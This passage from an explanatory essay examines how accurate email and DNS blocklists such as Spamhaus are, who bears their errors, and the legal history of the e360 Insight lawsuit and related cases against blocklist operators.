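Reassigned addresses stayed listed for three days on average, compared with nine for all listed addresses. But they were reassigned to a new user about once a day, so an entry that lasted three days would probably block somebody other than the abuser for most of that time.

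The best-known result is that a listing can affect up to 78 users for up to 44 days. The researchers do not show that any one address reached both maximums. Their second collection period also lasted 44 days, so some listings may have lasted longer. More importantly, they counted people at risk of being blocked and did not check whether anyone lost a message or a connection.

The counts do not measure Spamhaus either. Spamhaus appears in the paper's text as one of the lists in the collection, but not in the table of all 151 lists.

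Ramanathan and colleagues also surveyed 65 network operators through the mailing lists of forty operator groups. Of these, 85% used blocklists from outside their organisation, on average two paid and ten free, and 59% used them to block traffic directly. Only 34 answered the questions about reused addresses, of whom 26 thought that reassignment made blocklists less accurate and 19 thought that sharing did. The sample is small, and because participation was voluntary, operators with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. A few operators already exempted address ranges that they believed were reassigned, and one checked its own addresses against blocklists before giving them to new customers.

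Users have fewer options. In one case the paper describes, a man had to keep proving he was human to visit websites protected by Cloudflare, a large network company, because someone else behind the same address had been sending spam. Cloudflare advises people in this situation to restart their device or ask their internet provider for a different address. According to *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), published by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, a new address may be impossible to get or too expensive.

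### How much abuse free lists catch

*Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (Deri and Fusco, 2023) measured how many easy-to-detect scanners, machines that search for computers to attack, were on six free blocklists, none of them from Spamhaus. For three weeks, Deri and Fusco watched traffic at an Italian service provider with about 5,000 servers and a northern European university with more than 100,000 addresses. They counted an outside machine as a scanner if it contacted at least 128 unused addresses in a day, ignoring web traffic so as not to count search engines. They then checked each day's scanners against that day's copies of the blocklists.

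| Blocklist | Scanners listed, service provider | Scanners listed, university |
|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere | 50.5% | 14.6% |
| Emerging Threats | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| DShield | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| These three together | 50.9% | 14.7% |

The other three lists caught almost none, although one of them tracks only certain malware and was never meant to catch scanners. The best list's coverage was more than three times as high at the service provider as at the university, so a receiver can't assume that a coverage figure from another network applies to its own.

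Some of the missing scanners may not have been left out by mistake. Deri and Fusco noticed that some address ranges that contacted both networks belonged to companies that survey the internet commercially, and a blocklist might reasonably omit them.

They also looked for false positives and found none. The six lists included no visitors whose traffic had raised only minor warnings or none at all. However, the researchers did not examine visitors with somewhat more suspicious traffic, where mistakes are more likely, and did not determine how many listed addresses had never done anything malicious to the monitored networks.

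Researchers identified attackers of two servers in the Netherlands from failed logins and attempts to connect to closed ports. In one day's data, the blocklists they checked contained 73% of the web server's attackers but only 42% of the mail server's.

Plonka, Palacio and Perouli examined lists of domain names instead in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025). Some organisations run DNS resolvers that refuse to answer queries for listed domains, so their users can't reach dangerous websites. To see what such a service would block, the researchers recorded 890 million packets of DNS answers on an American research network from 19 to 25 June 2025. They compared the 1.79 million different names in these answers with three popular free lists of security threats.

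One list matched 2,907 names, another 236 and the third 27. The researchers had no independent record of which names were malicious, so the list with the most matches may have caught the most abuse or made the most mistakes. One list's curator kept blocking a frequently requested domain that another's made sure not to block. None of the three lists comes from Spamhaus or is intended for filtering mail.

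### Measurements that include Spamhaus

*HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers, who also counted the bounce messages at Coremail, used a year of its logs to collect the addresses of 50,987 servers that send mail for popular websites and email services. They then checked these addresses against blocklists, excluding the PBL, every 12 hours for two months. Spamhaus listed 17.31% of them at least once, and 76.88% appeared on at least one operator's list.

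The 17.31% may include many correct listings, so it is not a false-positive rate. Large email services do send spam, because some of their millions of customers are spammers or have lost control of their accounts. But even a correct listing can block all the mail that other customers send through the same server. The figure also counts any server that was listed even once in two months, so some may have been listed only briefly.

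The study also found a likely source of real mistakes. Some Spamhaus spamtraps use misspelt versions of popular mail domains, so someone who mistypes a friend's address can hit one. Mail to such a trap is therefore weaker evidence of spamming than mail to an address that nobody would type by accident. Coremail's customers tried to send 187,990 messages to Spamhaus traps in 15 months, a small part of Coremail's mail. The researchers do not say how many of these messages were honest mistakes.

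Removal can take longer than Spamhaus' published rules suggest. The researchers' test servers stayed on its address list for seven days after they stopped sending, although Spamhaus says CSS entries normally expire after three. The servers may have been on a list other than CSS, which would explain the difference. On most of the other lists tested, entries lasted seven to 30 days.

Virus Bulletin, a security publication, tests spam filters on real mail. In its *VBSpam comparative review November 2014* (2014), a product's score is the percentage of spam it catches minus five times the percentage of legitimate mail it blocks. A product needs 98 to pass, so one that blocks more than 0.4% of legitimate mail fails even if it catches all the spam. Blocked newsletters count for a fifth as much as other legitimate messages.

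Spamhaus' commercial data, used with SpamAssassin, comfortably passed an undated Virus Bulletin test, catching 99.3% of the spam and blocking no legitimate mail except some newsletters. SpamAssassin also examines message content, so the result wasn't due to the lists alone. Miller (2022), in *Are you using the most effective Spamhaus DNS Blocklist service?*, reports catch rates of 99.54% and 72.22% for two Spamhaus services in another Virus Bulletin test. Miller works for the seller, but the gap suggests that a result for one Spamhaus service may not hold for another.

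A perfect score for false positives is also weaker evidence when the test includes little legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) used 246,758 spam messages but only 2,811 legitimate ones. With a random sample of that size, a filter could make no mistakes and still have a true false-positive rate of about one in a thousand. Virus Bulletin warns that its figures are suitable for comparing products within a test, not for predicting what a customer will experience.

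### Why lists overlap so little

Lists of the same kind of abuse usually have different entries. *Blocklist Babel* (2021) covers 2,093 free lists with more than 13.5 million distinct entries over six months, and reports generally low overlap and poor documentation. In the study by Plonka and colleagues, the three lists together matched 3,140 names, but only 30 of these were on more than one list.

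One reason is specialisation. *BLAG*, by Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu, notes that each list serves a specific purpose and that lists can contain mistakes and stale entries. Each operator also has its own sensors and sees only the abuse that reaches them. A receiver that uses two lists covering different parts of the same problem will catch more abuse, but it can also block more innocent senders. If each list catches 30% of the abuse and blocks 1% of innocent senders, with no overlap in either group, the two together will catch 60% of the abuse and block 2% of innocent senders.

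In practice, the gain in coverage can be much smaller. The top three lists in Deri and Fusco's study together included 50.9% of the scanners at the service provider, barely more than the best list alone. They would have included 75.4% if each had listed different scanners. The lists had few entries in common overall, but nearly all the scanners on the two weaker lists were also on the best one. Low overlap between whole lists is therefore a poor guide to how much a second list will add on a particular network, and the receiver has to test the list on its own traffic.

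Alternatively, a receiver can block only what appears on two lists. This should remove many mistakes, though not those that both operators make for the same reason. It can also remove nearly all the benefit. On the research network, this rule would have blocked only 30 of the 3,140 names. Nobody knows whether the other 3,110 were listed correctly or by mistake, and the dispute over Interisle's count of malicious domains involves the same uncertainty.

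Ramanathan, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection*, describe a more selective method, which they call BLAG. It merges 157 lists as follows:

1. Each address gets a score for each list it has been on. The score halves with every fixed period since the address was last listed, so old accusations gradually lose their weight.
2. The receiver supplies a sample of addresses that it knows to be legitimate. Any that appear on the lists are known mistakes.
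3. Software of the kind that recommends films looks for addresses with a similar pattern of listings and drops those that resemble the known mistakes too closely.
4. BLAG widens some of the remaining entries to whole ranges, in the hope of catching future attackers. It leaves a range alone if it contains a known or likely mistake.

The method depends on the receiver knowing its own legitimate traffic, so it protects regular correspondents best. A small firm writing to the receiver for the first time would not be in the sample.

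### Who bears each error

| Error | Who bears most of the cost | Whether the receiver notices | Whether its freedom to drop the list helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed spam, or spam that arrives before the listing | The receiver and its users | Yes, because the spam arrives | Yes, if another list does better |
| False positive against a large sender | The sender and many of the receiver's users | Quickly, from complaints | Yes |
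| False positive against a small sender | The sender | Rarely | Very little |
| Collateral blocking | Innocent users of the same address or range | Rarely, unless many are affected | Very little, because the entry also stops real abuse |
| Late removal | The former offender or the address's next user | Rarely | Very little |

Part of the problem for small senders is that the harm from a false positive is spread thinly among receivers. Suppose a firm writes to 200 customers whose mail goes to 150 different receivers, most of which use the same blocklist. If the list wrongly includes the firm, most of its mail is blocked, but each receiver loses only one or two messages among thousands. Even a receiver that knew about the mistake would have little reason to switch lists. The firm has good reason to complain but no contract with the blocklist's operator.

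Few receivers use a second list that might contradict a mistaken entry. Li, Lu and colleagues found that about 95% of the domains in their count relied on only one blocklist operator. They also sent mail from a Spamhaus-listed address to 15 popular email services, and seven rejected more than 99% of it.

An error can also affect more than mail. The same researchers followed newly registered domains for a month and found that in 11 top-level domains, including .xyz and .online, the registry had suspended more than half of the blocklisted names, so they no longer worked. Spamhaus appeared to be the registries' main source.

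### What leaving a list can correct

Receivers can stop using a blocklist, which does help against lists that make many visible mistakes. NBER compared several lists, found some too strict to be practical, and confirmed its preference for Spamhaus. A list that few receivers use can't do much harm, however inaccurate it is. Spamhaus tells senders they can "happily ignore" a SPEWS listing.

This correction requires receivers to compare lists, and NBER was probably unusual in doing so. APNIC describes operators as "largely in the dark" about how effective blocklists are. They see the spam that gets through, so they are more likely to abandon a list for catching too little than for blocking too much. A blocklist provider may therefore keep more customers by adding doubtful entries than by leaving them out, as long as the mistakes affect senders that few people will miss.

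NBER's evaluation defends strict lists as "a public service", arguing that internet providers have an incentive to stop their customers' spam only because blocklists also block legitimate mail. This is a reasonable argument for some collateral blocking, since a provider can respond by removing the spammer. It does not justify false positives, where there is no spammer to remove. NBER itself chose not to use the strictest lists, which leaves other receivers to lose legitimate mail for the sake of that public service.

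Blocklist operators also have little reason to fix the problem if they regard rejecting mail as the receiver's decision, as Li, Lu and colleagues suggest some may. The researchers showed that outsiders could get innocent servers onto several lists, including Spamhaus's. Two of the operators they warned said that cost made defences difficult.

Ramanathan and colleagues suggest that receivers using spam lists greylist shared and reassigned addresses instead of blocking them. The receiver temporarily refuses a message and accepts it if the sender's server tries again later, as properly configured servers do and much spam software does not. For lists of machines that flood networks with traffic, they recommend blocking those addresses too, because stopping the attack matters more. Greylisting would avoid some of the harm, since an honest sender's message is delayed instead of lost. But the receiver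 has to set it up and may let in more spam, while most of the benefit goes to senders it doesn't know.

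## The e360 Insight lawsuit

A company that can't persuade Spamhaus to end a listing can sue. e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Wheeling, Illinois, sued Spamhaus in 2006. A judge awarded it more than $11 million within months, but five years later an appeals court reduced the award to three dollars. Spamhaus and several commentators treated this as a victory for blocklists, although no court in the case examined whether e360 was a spammer.

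### The listing and the claims

David Linhardt founded e360 in March 2003 and was its only employee until 2005. The company emailed advertisements for other businesses, which paid when a recipient clicked a link or bought something. It sent more than 6.6 billion messages before it closed in January 2008, according to trial judge Kocoras's *Memorandum Opinion* (2010). It leased or licensed most of the addresses it wrote to.

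Spamhaus put Linhardt and e360 on ROKSO, its register of spam operations, in December 2003, according to *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (Ripple, 2007). This was the first of two opinions in the case from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Kocoras wrote that the listings began in 2006, but Linhardt claimed to have lost business as early as 2004, which fits the earlier date.

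e360 claimed that no internet provider had ever excluded it, although the register's rule required three to have done so, and that it had told Spamhaus about the mistake without result. It also complained that Spamhaus listed companies that worked with it and refused to remove them until they broke off the relationship. Spamhaus (2011) describes e360 very differently, as a spammer that hid behind an array of shell companies, advertised counterfeit goods and sent much of its mail through hijacked computers.

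e360 sued for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. It also made two claims of tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting somebody's business with others. One concerned its existing contracts and the other concerned business that it expected to win. It wanted money, its removal from the register and a notice on Spamhaus' website admitting the error.

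### Spamhaus answers, then leaves

The case began in an Illinois state court, which issued a temporary order against Spamhaus. Spamhaus' lawyers moved the case to the federal court in Chicago and filed an answer there on 21 July 2006. They denied many of the allegations and raised fourteen defences, including that the court lacked personal jurisdiction (the power to bind a particular defendant) over an organisation based in Britain.

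The two sides came before Judge Charles Kocoras on 23 August. Spamhaus' lawyer interrupted him near the start to say that his client wanted no further part in the defence, and that he had authority only to withdraw its answer and then withdraw from the case himself. When Kocoras asked whether Spamhaus wanted to lose, the lawyer replied that it knew a default judgment was a real possibility and was prepared to take the risk. Kocoras told him to let his client know that losing was "a dead-bang certainty".

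A court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who doesn't contest the case. The court takes the facts in the complaint as true and holds the defendant liable without a trial. If the plaintiff alleged that a listing was false, the court treats it as false for the purposes of the case, whatever evidence the defendant might have produced. The plaintiff still has to prove how much money it lost.

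Spamhaus' reasons for leaving are uncertain. *Spamhaus fights US court domain threat*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, attributes the decision to principle and to a fear that defending one case would invite nuisance suits from other spammers. John Levine, in a comment on his CircleID article *Spamhaus Appeal*, guessed that a lawyer had wrongly told Spamhaus it could safely ignore an American default judgment in England. Spamhaus itself blames a "procedural blunder" by a law firm with little experience of the federal courts. The transcript doesn't fit that explanation well, since the lawyer told the judge that Spamhaus knew what was likely to happen. But its next lawyers told Kocoras that Spamhaus had received conflicting advice and misunderstood the law, so it may have known that it would lose but not understood what else it was giving up.

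A foreign defendant that believes an American court has no jurisdiction over it can stay away and later attack any judgment as void. If it loses that argument, it has usually lost the chance to argue about anything else. Alternatively, it can appear in court and press the objection until the judge rules. Spamhaus appeared and raised the objection, but abandoned it before Judge Kocoras had ruled. Courts treat this as a waiver, a deliberate surrender of a right, and rarely let a party take it back.

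### What the judgment ordered

On 13 September 2006 Kocoras awarded e360 $11,715,000, the full amount that Linhardt had claimed in a sworn statement, plus $1,917.50 in costs. He refused punitive damages and lawyers' fees. He also issued a permanent injunction, a court order telling a party what it must or must not do. It had four main terms:

- Spamhaus must not cause anyone to block or delay e360's mail, by a ROKSO listing or otherwise, unless it could show by "clear and convincing evidence" that e360 had violated American law.
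- It must not list e360's other networks as spammers without meeting the same standard.
- It must not urge e360's customers or suppliers to stop dealing with the company, or tell them that e360 was a spammer.
- It must display a notice on its website for six months, in words that e360 approved, saying that it had listed e360 by mistake and that e360 was not a spammer.

Spamhaus did not comply. BetaNews' *Spamhaus Won't Pay Alleged Spammer* (2006) quotes its statement that the ruling was "meaningless" for a British organisation, which would go on listing e360 "as usual". The British law firm Osborne Clarke thought e360 would have great difficulty collecting the money. Its *Spamhaus blacklisting unleashes US whirlwind* explained that British courts normally enforce a foreign judgment only if the foreign court had considered the merits. It added that the Illinois court had no jurisdiction, provided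 that Spamhaus did no business in America and had never voluntarily submitted to the court. The second reason was much less certain, since Spamhaus had filed an answer there.

### The attempt on spamhaus.org

e360 therefore tried to enforce the injunction through Spamhaus' domain name. On 29 September, according to Osborne Clarke, it asked Kocoras to act against Spamhaus for disobeying him. It wanted three things: the suspension of spamhaus.org until Spamhaus complied, measures to keep third parties from using Spamhaus' technology, and a fine for every day of disobedience. If outsiders went on using the technology, e360 wanted permission to add them as defendants, which could have brought in receivers. Kocoras considered this too broad and told e360 to draft something narrower. The draft asked only for the suspension of the domain, either by ICANN or by Tucows, the registrar that had supplied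 the name.

Suspending the domain would have disabled Spamhaus' blocklists as well as its website. Lookups in the lists depend on the same domain, so without it every address would have appeared unlisted and spam would have passed the check.

*Spamhaus Tests U.S. Control Over Internet*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggested that Spamhaus could register a new name under .uk, whose registry would probably ignore an American court. This would have restored the website, but mail receivers that queried the lists under the old name would have had to change their settings, which many administrators rarely look at.

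ICANN objected that it could not do what e360 wanted. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Evron's *ICANN Issues a Statement on the Spamhaus Case*, said that it was not a party to the case and had neither the ability nor the authority to suspend any individual domain. According to a message in the GNSO email list's *court supervision, follow on article*, ICANN later added that only the registrar, or in certain instances the registry, could do so. Jonathan Zittrain, who had led the Harvard class on blocklists in 1999, saw no cause for panic. In a message copied into the comments on the Princeton post, he wrote that the alarming document was only the plaintiff's proposal and that an alert judge would not sign it.

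On 19 October, Kocoras refused to order the suspension of Spamhaus' domain name. He gave two reasons in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (Kocoras, 2006). First, ICANN and Tucows were not parties to the case. An injunction can bind outsiders only if they act in concert with the defendant, and nothing indicated that either organization lacked independence from Spamhaus. Second, the suspension would have stopped all of Spamhaus' lawful activity under that name along with the conduct he had prohibited. He wrote that he would not tolerate disobedience, but that he would not impose a disproportionate penalty for it either.

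The judge refused without prejudice, so e360 could try again with a better request. His reasons also left courts able to act against a blocklist operator's domain. Commenters on the Princeton post noted that the .org registry was in the United States and could easily remove the name if a court ordered it to. e360's draft had not mentioned the registry.

Eight months later, Spamhaus took the other side of a similar argument when it pressed the Austrian registry nic.at to suspend phishing domains without a court order. Its positions were consistent, because the phishing domains were used for fraud and spamhaus.org was used mostly for lawful purposes. But spamhaus.org had survived partly because a judge considered what other harm a suspension would cause before anyone carried it out.

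### The first appeal

By October Spamhaus had decided to defend itself after all. Jenner & Block, a large Chicago law firm, took the case for free and asked Kocoras to set the default aside. He refused at the hearing, without waiting for written arguments, because Spamhaus had knowingly chosen not to defend itself. The Seventh Circuit heard the appeal in June 2007 and decided it on 30 August.

Spamhaus' new lawyers asked the appeals court to require judges to check that they have jurisdiction before entering a default against a foreign, non-profit, internet-based organisation. The precedents they relied on all concerned defendants who had never appeared, whereas Spamhaus had moved the case to federal court and filed an answer objecting to jurisdiction. Spamhaus also wanted the written notice that defendants who had appeared were entitled to before a default judgment. Ripple, writing for the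 three judges, saw no reason to let Spamhaus escape the consequences of its decision, and the court upheld its liability.

Levine, a critic of e360, thought this part of the ruling was inevitable, because otherwise any losing defendant in the Midwest could have restarted its case by telling its lawyers to withdraw.

The appeals court set aside the award and sent the question of damages back to Kocoras for a proper inquiry. Linhardt had put his lost contracts at $2,465,000 and the lost value of his business at $9,250,000. His statement did not describe his relationship with the companies involved before Spamhaus listed him, so it could not show that the profits had ever been likely.

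The appeals court also threw out the injunction. Kocoras had assumed that e360 was entitled to one because it had won and nobody had objected. He should first have considered whether money would be an adequate remedy, how an injunction would affect each side, and whether it would harm the public. That error was enough to throw out the injunction, but the court also explained why its terms were wrong.

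The default had established that Spamhaus' description of e360 as a spammer was false when Spamhaus published it, so Spamhaus could not rely on the same grounds again. But a company that was not a spammer on one date may become one later, and Ripple wrote that e360 should not get "a free pass for all time". If Spamhaus found new evidence that e360 met the register's criteria, it could list the company again, and e360 would have to prove in a new case that the new listing was false. The compulsory notice failed for the same reason. It would have told readers that e360 was not currently a spammer, which the default had not established.

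The injunction had also changed the test for a listing. It allowed Spamhaus to list e360 only for violating American law, but according to the complaint, Spamhaus listed companies for breaking internet providers' terms of use. e360 had never alleged that Spamhaus accused it of a crime. At most, the default showed that Spamhaus had misapplied its own criteria once, which gave a court no basis for replacing them. The change would have mattered a great deal because bulk mail can be lawful and still be spam by Spamhaus' definition.

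Finally, Spamhaus would have had to justify any new listing by clear and convincing evidence. This in effect presumed that its future statements would be wrongful. Ripple noted that orders forbidding future speech raise serious First Amendment questions, but the court did not decide them. It left Kocoras free to consider a narrower injunction.

The Wisconsin Law Journal (2007) objected that this reasoning would defeat permanent injunctions in most, if not all, defamation cases. Under it, a court could never permanently forbid a false accusation that a man cheated on his wife, because he might cheat next year. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it means that Spamhaus won on a general point of defamation law, not on any special protection for blocklists. But the rule is harder on a listed company than on most victims of a false statement. Receivers refuse the company's mail for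 as long as the entry lasts, and even if the company wins in court, the operator can list it again on new grounds, and the company would have to sue again.

### From $135 million to three dollars

With liability settled, e360 had only to show what it had lost. Its figures changed at almost every stage.

| Date | Amount | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | $11,715,000 | Linhardt's sworn statement | Kocoras awarded it; the appeals court set it aside in 2007 |
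| September 2008 | $135 million | e360's late answers to Spamhaus' questions | Kocoras struck out everything above $11.7 million |
| March 2010, just before trial | $122,271,346 | Linhardt's revised spreadsheets | Kocoras excluded them |
| March 2010, closing argument | $30 million | e360's lawyers | Kocoras rejected it |
| June 2010 | $27,002 | Kocoras' award | The appeals court set it aside |
| September 2011 | $3 | The appeals court's instructions | Final |

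Much of the trouble came in discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must disclose its evidence. Hamilton (2011) recounts it with some exasperation in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, the appeals court's second opinion. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning under oath. Kocoras ordered e360 to answer Spamhaus' written questions by 13 August 2008, and it missed the deadline. e360 had previously said that only Linhardt knew about the losses, but when it gave fuller answers in September, it named sixteen new witnesses. Kocoras barred all sixteen, and Hamilton thought Kocoras could reasonably have dismissed the whole case.

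At the trial in March 2010, Linhardt multiplied his estimated revenue per message by the number of messages he believed receivers had blocked. He put that number at about 3 billion, almost half of everything e360 had sent. He reached this figure by assuming that if one error message from a mail domain mentioned Spamhaus, the domain had blocked all of e360's mail for the whole year. His own evidence contradicted this assumption, because it showed that people at 19 of the 100 domains on his list had received and clicked on e360's messages in 2006. Those 19 domains held 42 million of the 71 million addresses in e360's active records.

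A more careful company would also have found this hard to prove. A bounce message shows that a receiver refused one message, but not what happened to the next one. Spamhaus couldn't supply the missing numbers because it offered its list of spammers free online without recording who consulted it. The evidence would have to come from the many receivers, who have no obvious reason to help.

Linhardt's other estimates were also bad. He claimed revenue of $29.85 for every thousand messages in 2004, but e360's accounts supported $5.09 at most. For a campaign in July 2007 he used a click rate of 11.25%, although only 695 of 55,141 messages, or 1.26%, had led to a click. His original estimate of $9.25 million for the lost value of the business assumed a price of 25 cents per email address. Another company had once asked that price for a database it owned, but there was no evidence that anybody had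 paid it, and e360 didn't own most of its addresses. Kocoras found that e360's total profit over its five years was less than $332,000.

Kocoras accepted that Spamhaus' actions had lost e360 three customers, who together had paid about $27,000 a month. Linhardt wanted 48 months of those payments, but he had admitted that long contracts were not normal in the industry, so Kocoras allowed one month. He added a dollar for defamation and another for interference with future business. Since e360 had closed, he saw no need for an injunction.

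Spamhaus contested even the $27,000 award. In *The Spamhaus Project's Memorandum in Support of Rule 59(e) Motion*, Martin, Jiménez-Ekman and Dunn (2010) argued that e360 had first produced the monthly figures after discovery closed, that Kocoras had already struck them out, and that they might include income from Linhardt's other companies. They also argued that the $27,000 was revenue, and that the law compensates only lost profit because a business that loses work usually saves some costs.

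The profit argument succeeded on appeal. e360 replied that all the revenue was profit because it had already paid to send the messages. But Linhardt had admitted that e360 owed royalty fees whenever its mail earned money, and e360 had offered no evidence of their size. On 2 September 2011 the Seventh Circuit ordered a judgment of one dollar on each of the three claims. Hamilton wrote that a party that neglects discovery can lose a case it was certain to win.

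### Whether the case vindicated blocklists

Spamhaus announced a "victory". In the commentary *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*, the lawyer Balasubramani was pleased to see it prevail, and Levine had already written in 2007 that it had won on substance. They are right financially, since e360 got almost nothing. Spamhaus also kept its domain and its freedom to add to its blocklists.

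Spamhaus still lost on all three claims, and the finding that it had defamed e360 and interfered with its business was never overturned. The award was only three dollars, one for each claim, because e360 couldn't prove its losses. The small award doesn't show whether e360 deserved to be on the register.

The finding of liability does not show whether the original listing was accurate, because it followed from the default and the judges had to treat the listing as false without examining it. At a trial, the court could have examined whether three providers had cut off e360's service, as Spamhaus' own rule required for a listing, and what evidence Spamhaus had. According to Spamhaus, a federal judge called e360 a spammer when he ruled against the company in its separate suit against the internet provider Comcast, but he was not reviewing the December 2003 listing.

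The courts also never decided whether a blocklist operator is liable for a false listing. Spamhaus had withdrawn its defences, so no court ruled on whether calling a company a spammer is a statement of fact or an opinion, or whether an operator is responsible for losses when receivers, not the operator, refuse the mail. The case doesn't settle whether American courts have jurisdiction over a foreign operator either, because Spamhaus abandoned its objection.

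In the 2011 opinion, Hamilton wrote that "Spamhaus itself did not actually block any email", which is what Spamhaus has always said. He was addressing a discovery dispute in which e360 wanted the names of Spamhaus' staff, on the theory that they might know how many of its messages receivers had blocked. Hamilton was explaining why they probably wouldn't. The sentence does not decide who is responsible for the results of a listing, since the same opinion left Spamhaus liable for interfering with e360's contracts.

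The rulings on remedies are more useful to blocklist operators because the appeals court's reasons for them don't depend on whether e360 was a spammer. A listed company must prove its lost profits with reasonable certainty, and one false entry doesn't entitle it to new listing criteria or to immunity from future entries. For a small firm, a lawsuit is therefore a poor substitute for a working removal procedure, because even with perfect accounts the firm might spend years in court to recover a few months' profit.

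A larger company with sound accounts and customers willing to testify could have won far more in damages against a defendant that had already defaulted. Hamilton remarked that e360 needed only a reasonable estimate of its losses. Spamhaus later took the same risk when it did not respond in time to a lawsuit over a listing by the marketing company DatabaseUSA. The default judgment in 2020 again awarded a single dollar, according to The Internet Patrol, which suggests that DatabaseUSA could not prove a loss or had given up trying.

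## Other lawsuits, network attacks and shutdowns

e360 came away from its suit against Spamhaus with three dollars, and the courts never decided whether a blocklist operator is liable for a mistaken listing. Judges in other cases came closer to that question, and to the related one of whether a receiver is liable for refusing mail. They mostly ruled for the operator or the receiver, though often at an early stage or on narrow grounds. None of these suits closed a blocklist. An attack on its servers did close one, and other lists have blocked large amounts of innocent mail because of the way they shut down or lapsed.

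### Listed companies against MAPS

In 2000 and 2001, MAPS, which ran the original RBL, was in disputes with several companies it had listed. It added Media3, a Massachusetts hosting company, to the list in June 2000. Media3 sued in December and asked a federal court to order MAPS to remove it.

The court refused the order in January 2001. One reason, according to InternetNews' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001), was that Media3 had not shown irreparable injury, meaning harm that money could not later put right. Another was the court's doubt that MAPS had defamed Media3 by calling it "spam-friendly", "because the statement appears to be accurate", as quoted in McCullagh's *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (2001). In the e360 case, no court considered whether the accusation was true, because of the default.

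The Media3 ruling did not establish that the description was true, because a judge ruling on a preliminary injunction only estimates who is likely to win. The parties settled before trial, in August 2001, on confidential terms, and MAPS agreed to take Media3's mail servers off the list. Although Media3 lost in court, it got the result it had sued for, perhaps in return for undisclosed changes.

The polling company Harris Interactive sued MAPS, along with AOL and Microsoft's Hotmail, which used the RBL. ClickZ's *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case* reported that a judge refused Harris a temporary order against MAPS. But AOL and Hotmail agreed to accept Harris's mail while MAPS still listed the company. They had little reason to pay lawyers to defend MAPS's opinion of Harris, and some of their users presumably wanted its surveys. MAPS delisted Harris in August 2001 in return for a promise to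 use confirmed opt-in.

According to Computerworld New Zealand's *Restraining order placed on antispam group*, the advertising company 24/7 Media said that a federal judge in Denver had temporarily barred MAPS from listing Exactis, a 24/7 Media subsidiary. A fourth opponent, the software firm Black Ice, was still suing in August 2001.

Even a successful defence costs money. The group eMarketersAmerica sued Spamhaus and SPEWS in Florida, and the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so the group could not bring it again. LinuxSecurity's *Florida Anti-Spam Activists Win Case Against Junk Mailers Despite Costs* reports that the defendants still had to pay their own lawyers and hoped donations would cover the bill. Legal bills may also have contributed to MAPS's decision to start charging receivers, which it did the same year it settled with Media3 and Harris.

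### What Section 230 protects

Later American defendants had a better argument than the truth of a listing. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects providers and users of an "interactive computer service", a term that courts read broadly. Three of its provisions matter for blocklists:

- Under (c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else supplied.
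- Under (c)(2)(A), a provider or user is not liable for restricting access, voluntarily and in good faith, to material it considers objectionable.
- Under (c)(2)(B), a provider or user is not liable for giving others the technical means to restrict access to such material.

Put simply, the provisions cover passing on other people's accusations, blocking messages and supplying tools for blocking.

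### Forwarded complaints: OptInRealBig v. IronPort

OptInRealBig (OptIn) sent millions of commercial emails a day. SpamCop, a subsidiary of IronPort Systems, ran a blocklist and also forwarded its users' spam complaints to the internet providers that carried the mail. SpamCop counted 89,000 complaints about OptIn in April 2004. OptIn sued for trade libel, interference with its contracts and unfair competition. It argued that SpamCop sent duplicate reports, which made the complaints look more numerous than they were.

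OptIn first won a temporary order that barred SpamCop from sending complaints to any provider except OptIn's own and from removing the complainers' email addresses, according to ClickZ's *OptInRealBig Wins TRO Against SpamCop*. The court rescinded the order a day later, Pinsent Masons reported.

On 25 June 2004 Judge Armstrong refused a longer injunction. Her first reason in the *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2004) was section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act. SpamCop forwarded its users' complaints unaltered, apart from removing the user's address and adding a link to a page warning that SpamCop could not verify the complaint. She did not think either step contributed to the content.

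Armstrong added that she would have refused the injunction even without Section 230. OptIn had not proved that SpamCop sent duplicates to the same provider, or that it acted with malice. OptIn also wanted the complainers' addresses, supposedly so that it could stop writing to them, but it could not name a law requiring SpamCop to hand them over. SpamCop withheld them to protect its users from retaliation and to prevent "list washing", in which a spammer removes the few people who complain and keeps mailing everyone else.

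The evidence also showed how providers used the reports. Sonic, an internet provider, said it investigated each case and treated SpamCop's reports as one source among several. The owner of a small company, Cheap Unix Hosting, said he had terminated customers based on SpamCop complaints alone, because his own network suppliers would otherwise have cut him off. Armstrong accepted that the reports could strongly influence a provider but wrote that providers "ultimately make the decision". This describes Sonic well, but the owner of Cheap Unix Hosting could have refused to act only by risking his whole business.

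Her ruling helps blocklist operators less than it seems to, because it was preliminary and concerned forwarded complaints, not SpamCop's blocklist. An SBL record written by a Spamhaus investigator is Spamhaus' own accusation, so Section 230(c)(1) would not obviously protect Spamhaus.

### A mistaken listing: Pallorium v. Jared

Stephen Jared, who traded as Osirusoft, published free lists of open relays, mail servers that forward messages from anyone and so hide where spam comes from. His software tested a server by trying to send a message through it and listed the server if the message came back. At one point, receivers checked between 12% and 20% of all email against his lists, a figure that seems to come from Jared's own testimony.

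Pallorium, a private investigation agency, found its address on the lists. Its president called to report a mistake, and Jared swore at him. Pallorium sued for negligence, interference with its business and unfair business practices.

The California Court of Appeal ruled for Jared on 11 January 2007. In *Pallorium, Inc. v. Jared*, O'Leary (2007) relied on (c)(2)(B), the protection for technical means. Pallorium argued that Jared had listed servers because of how their owners had configured them, not because of what their messages contained. O'Leary answered that it was enough that Jared had built the filter to keep out mail he found objectionable, and that whether it also caught legitimate mail was "irrelevant". Because (c)(2)(B), unlike (c)(2)(A), does not mention good faith, the court did not need to examine Jared's motives.

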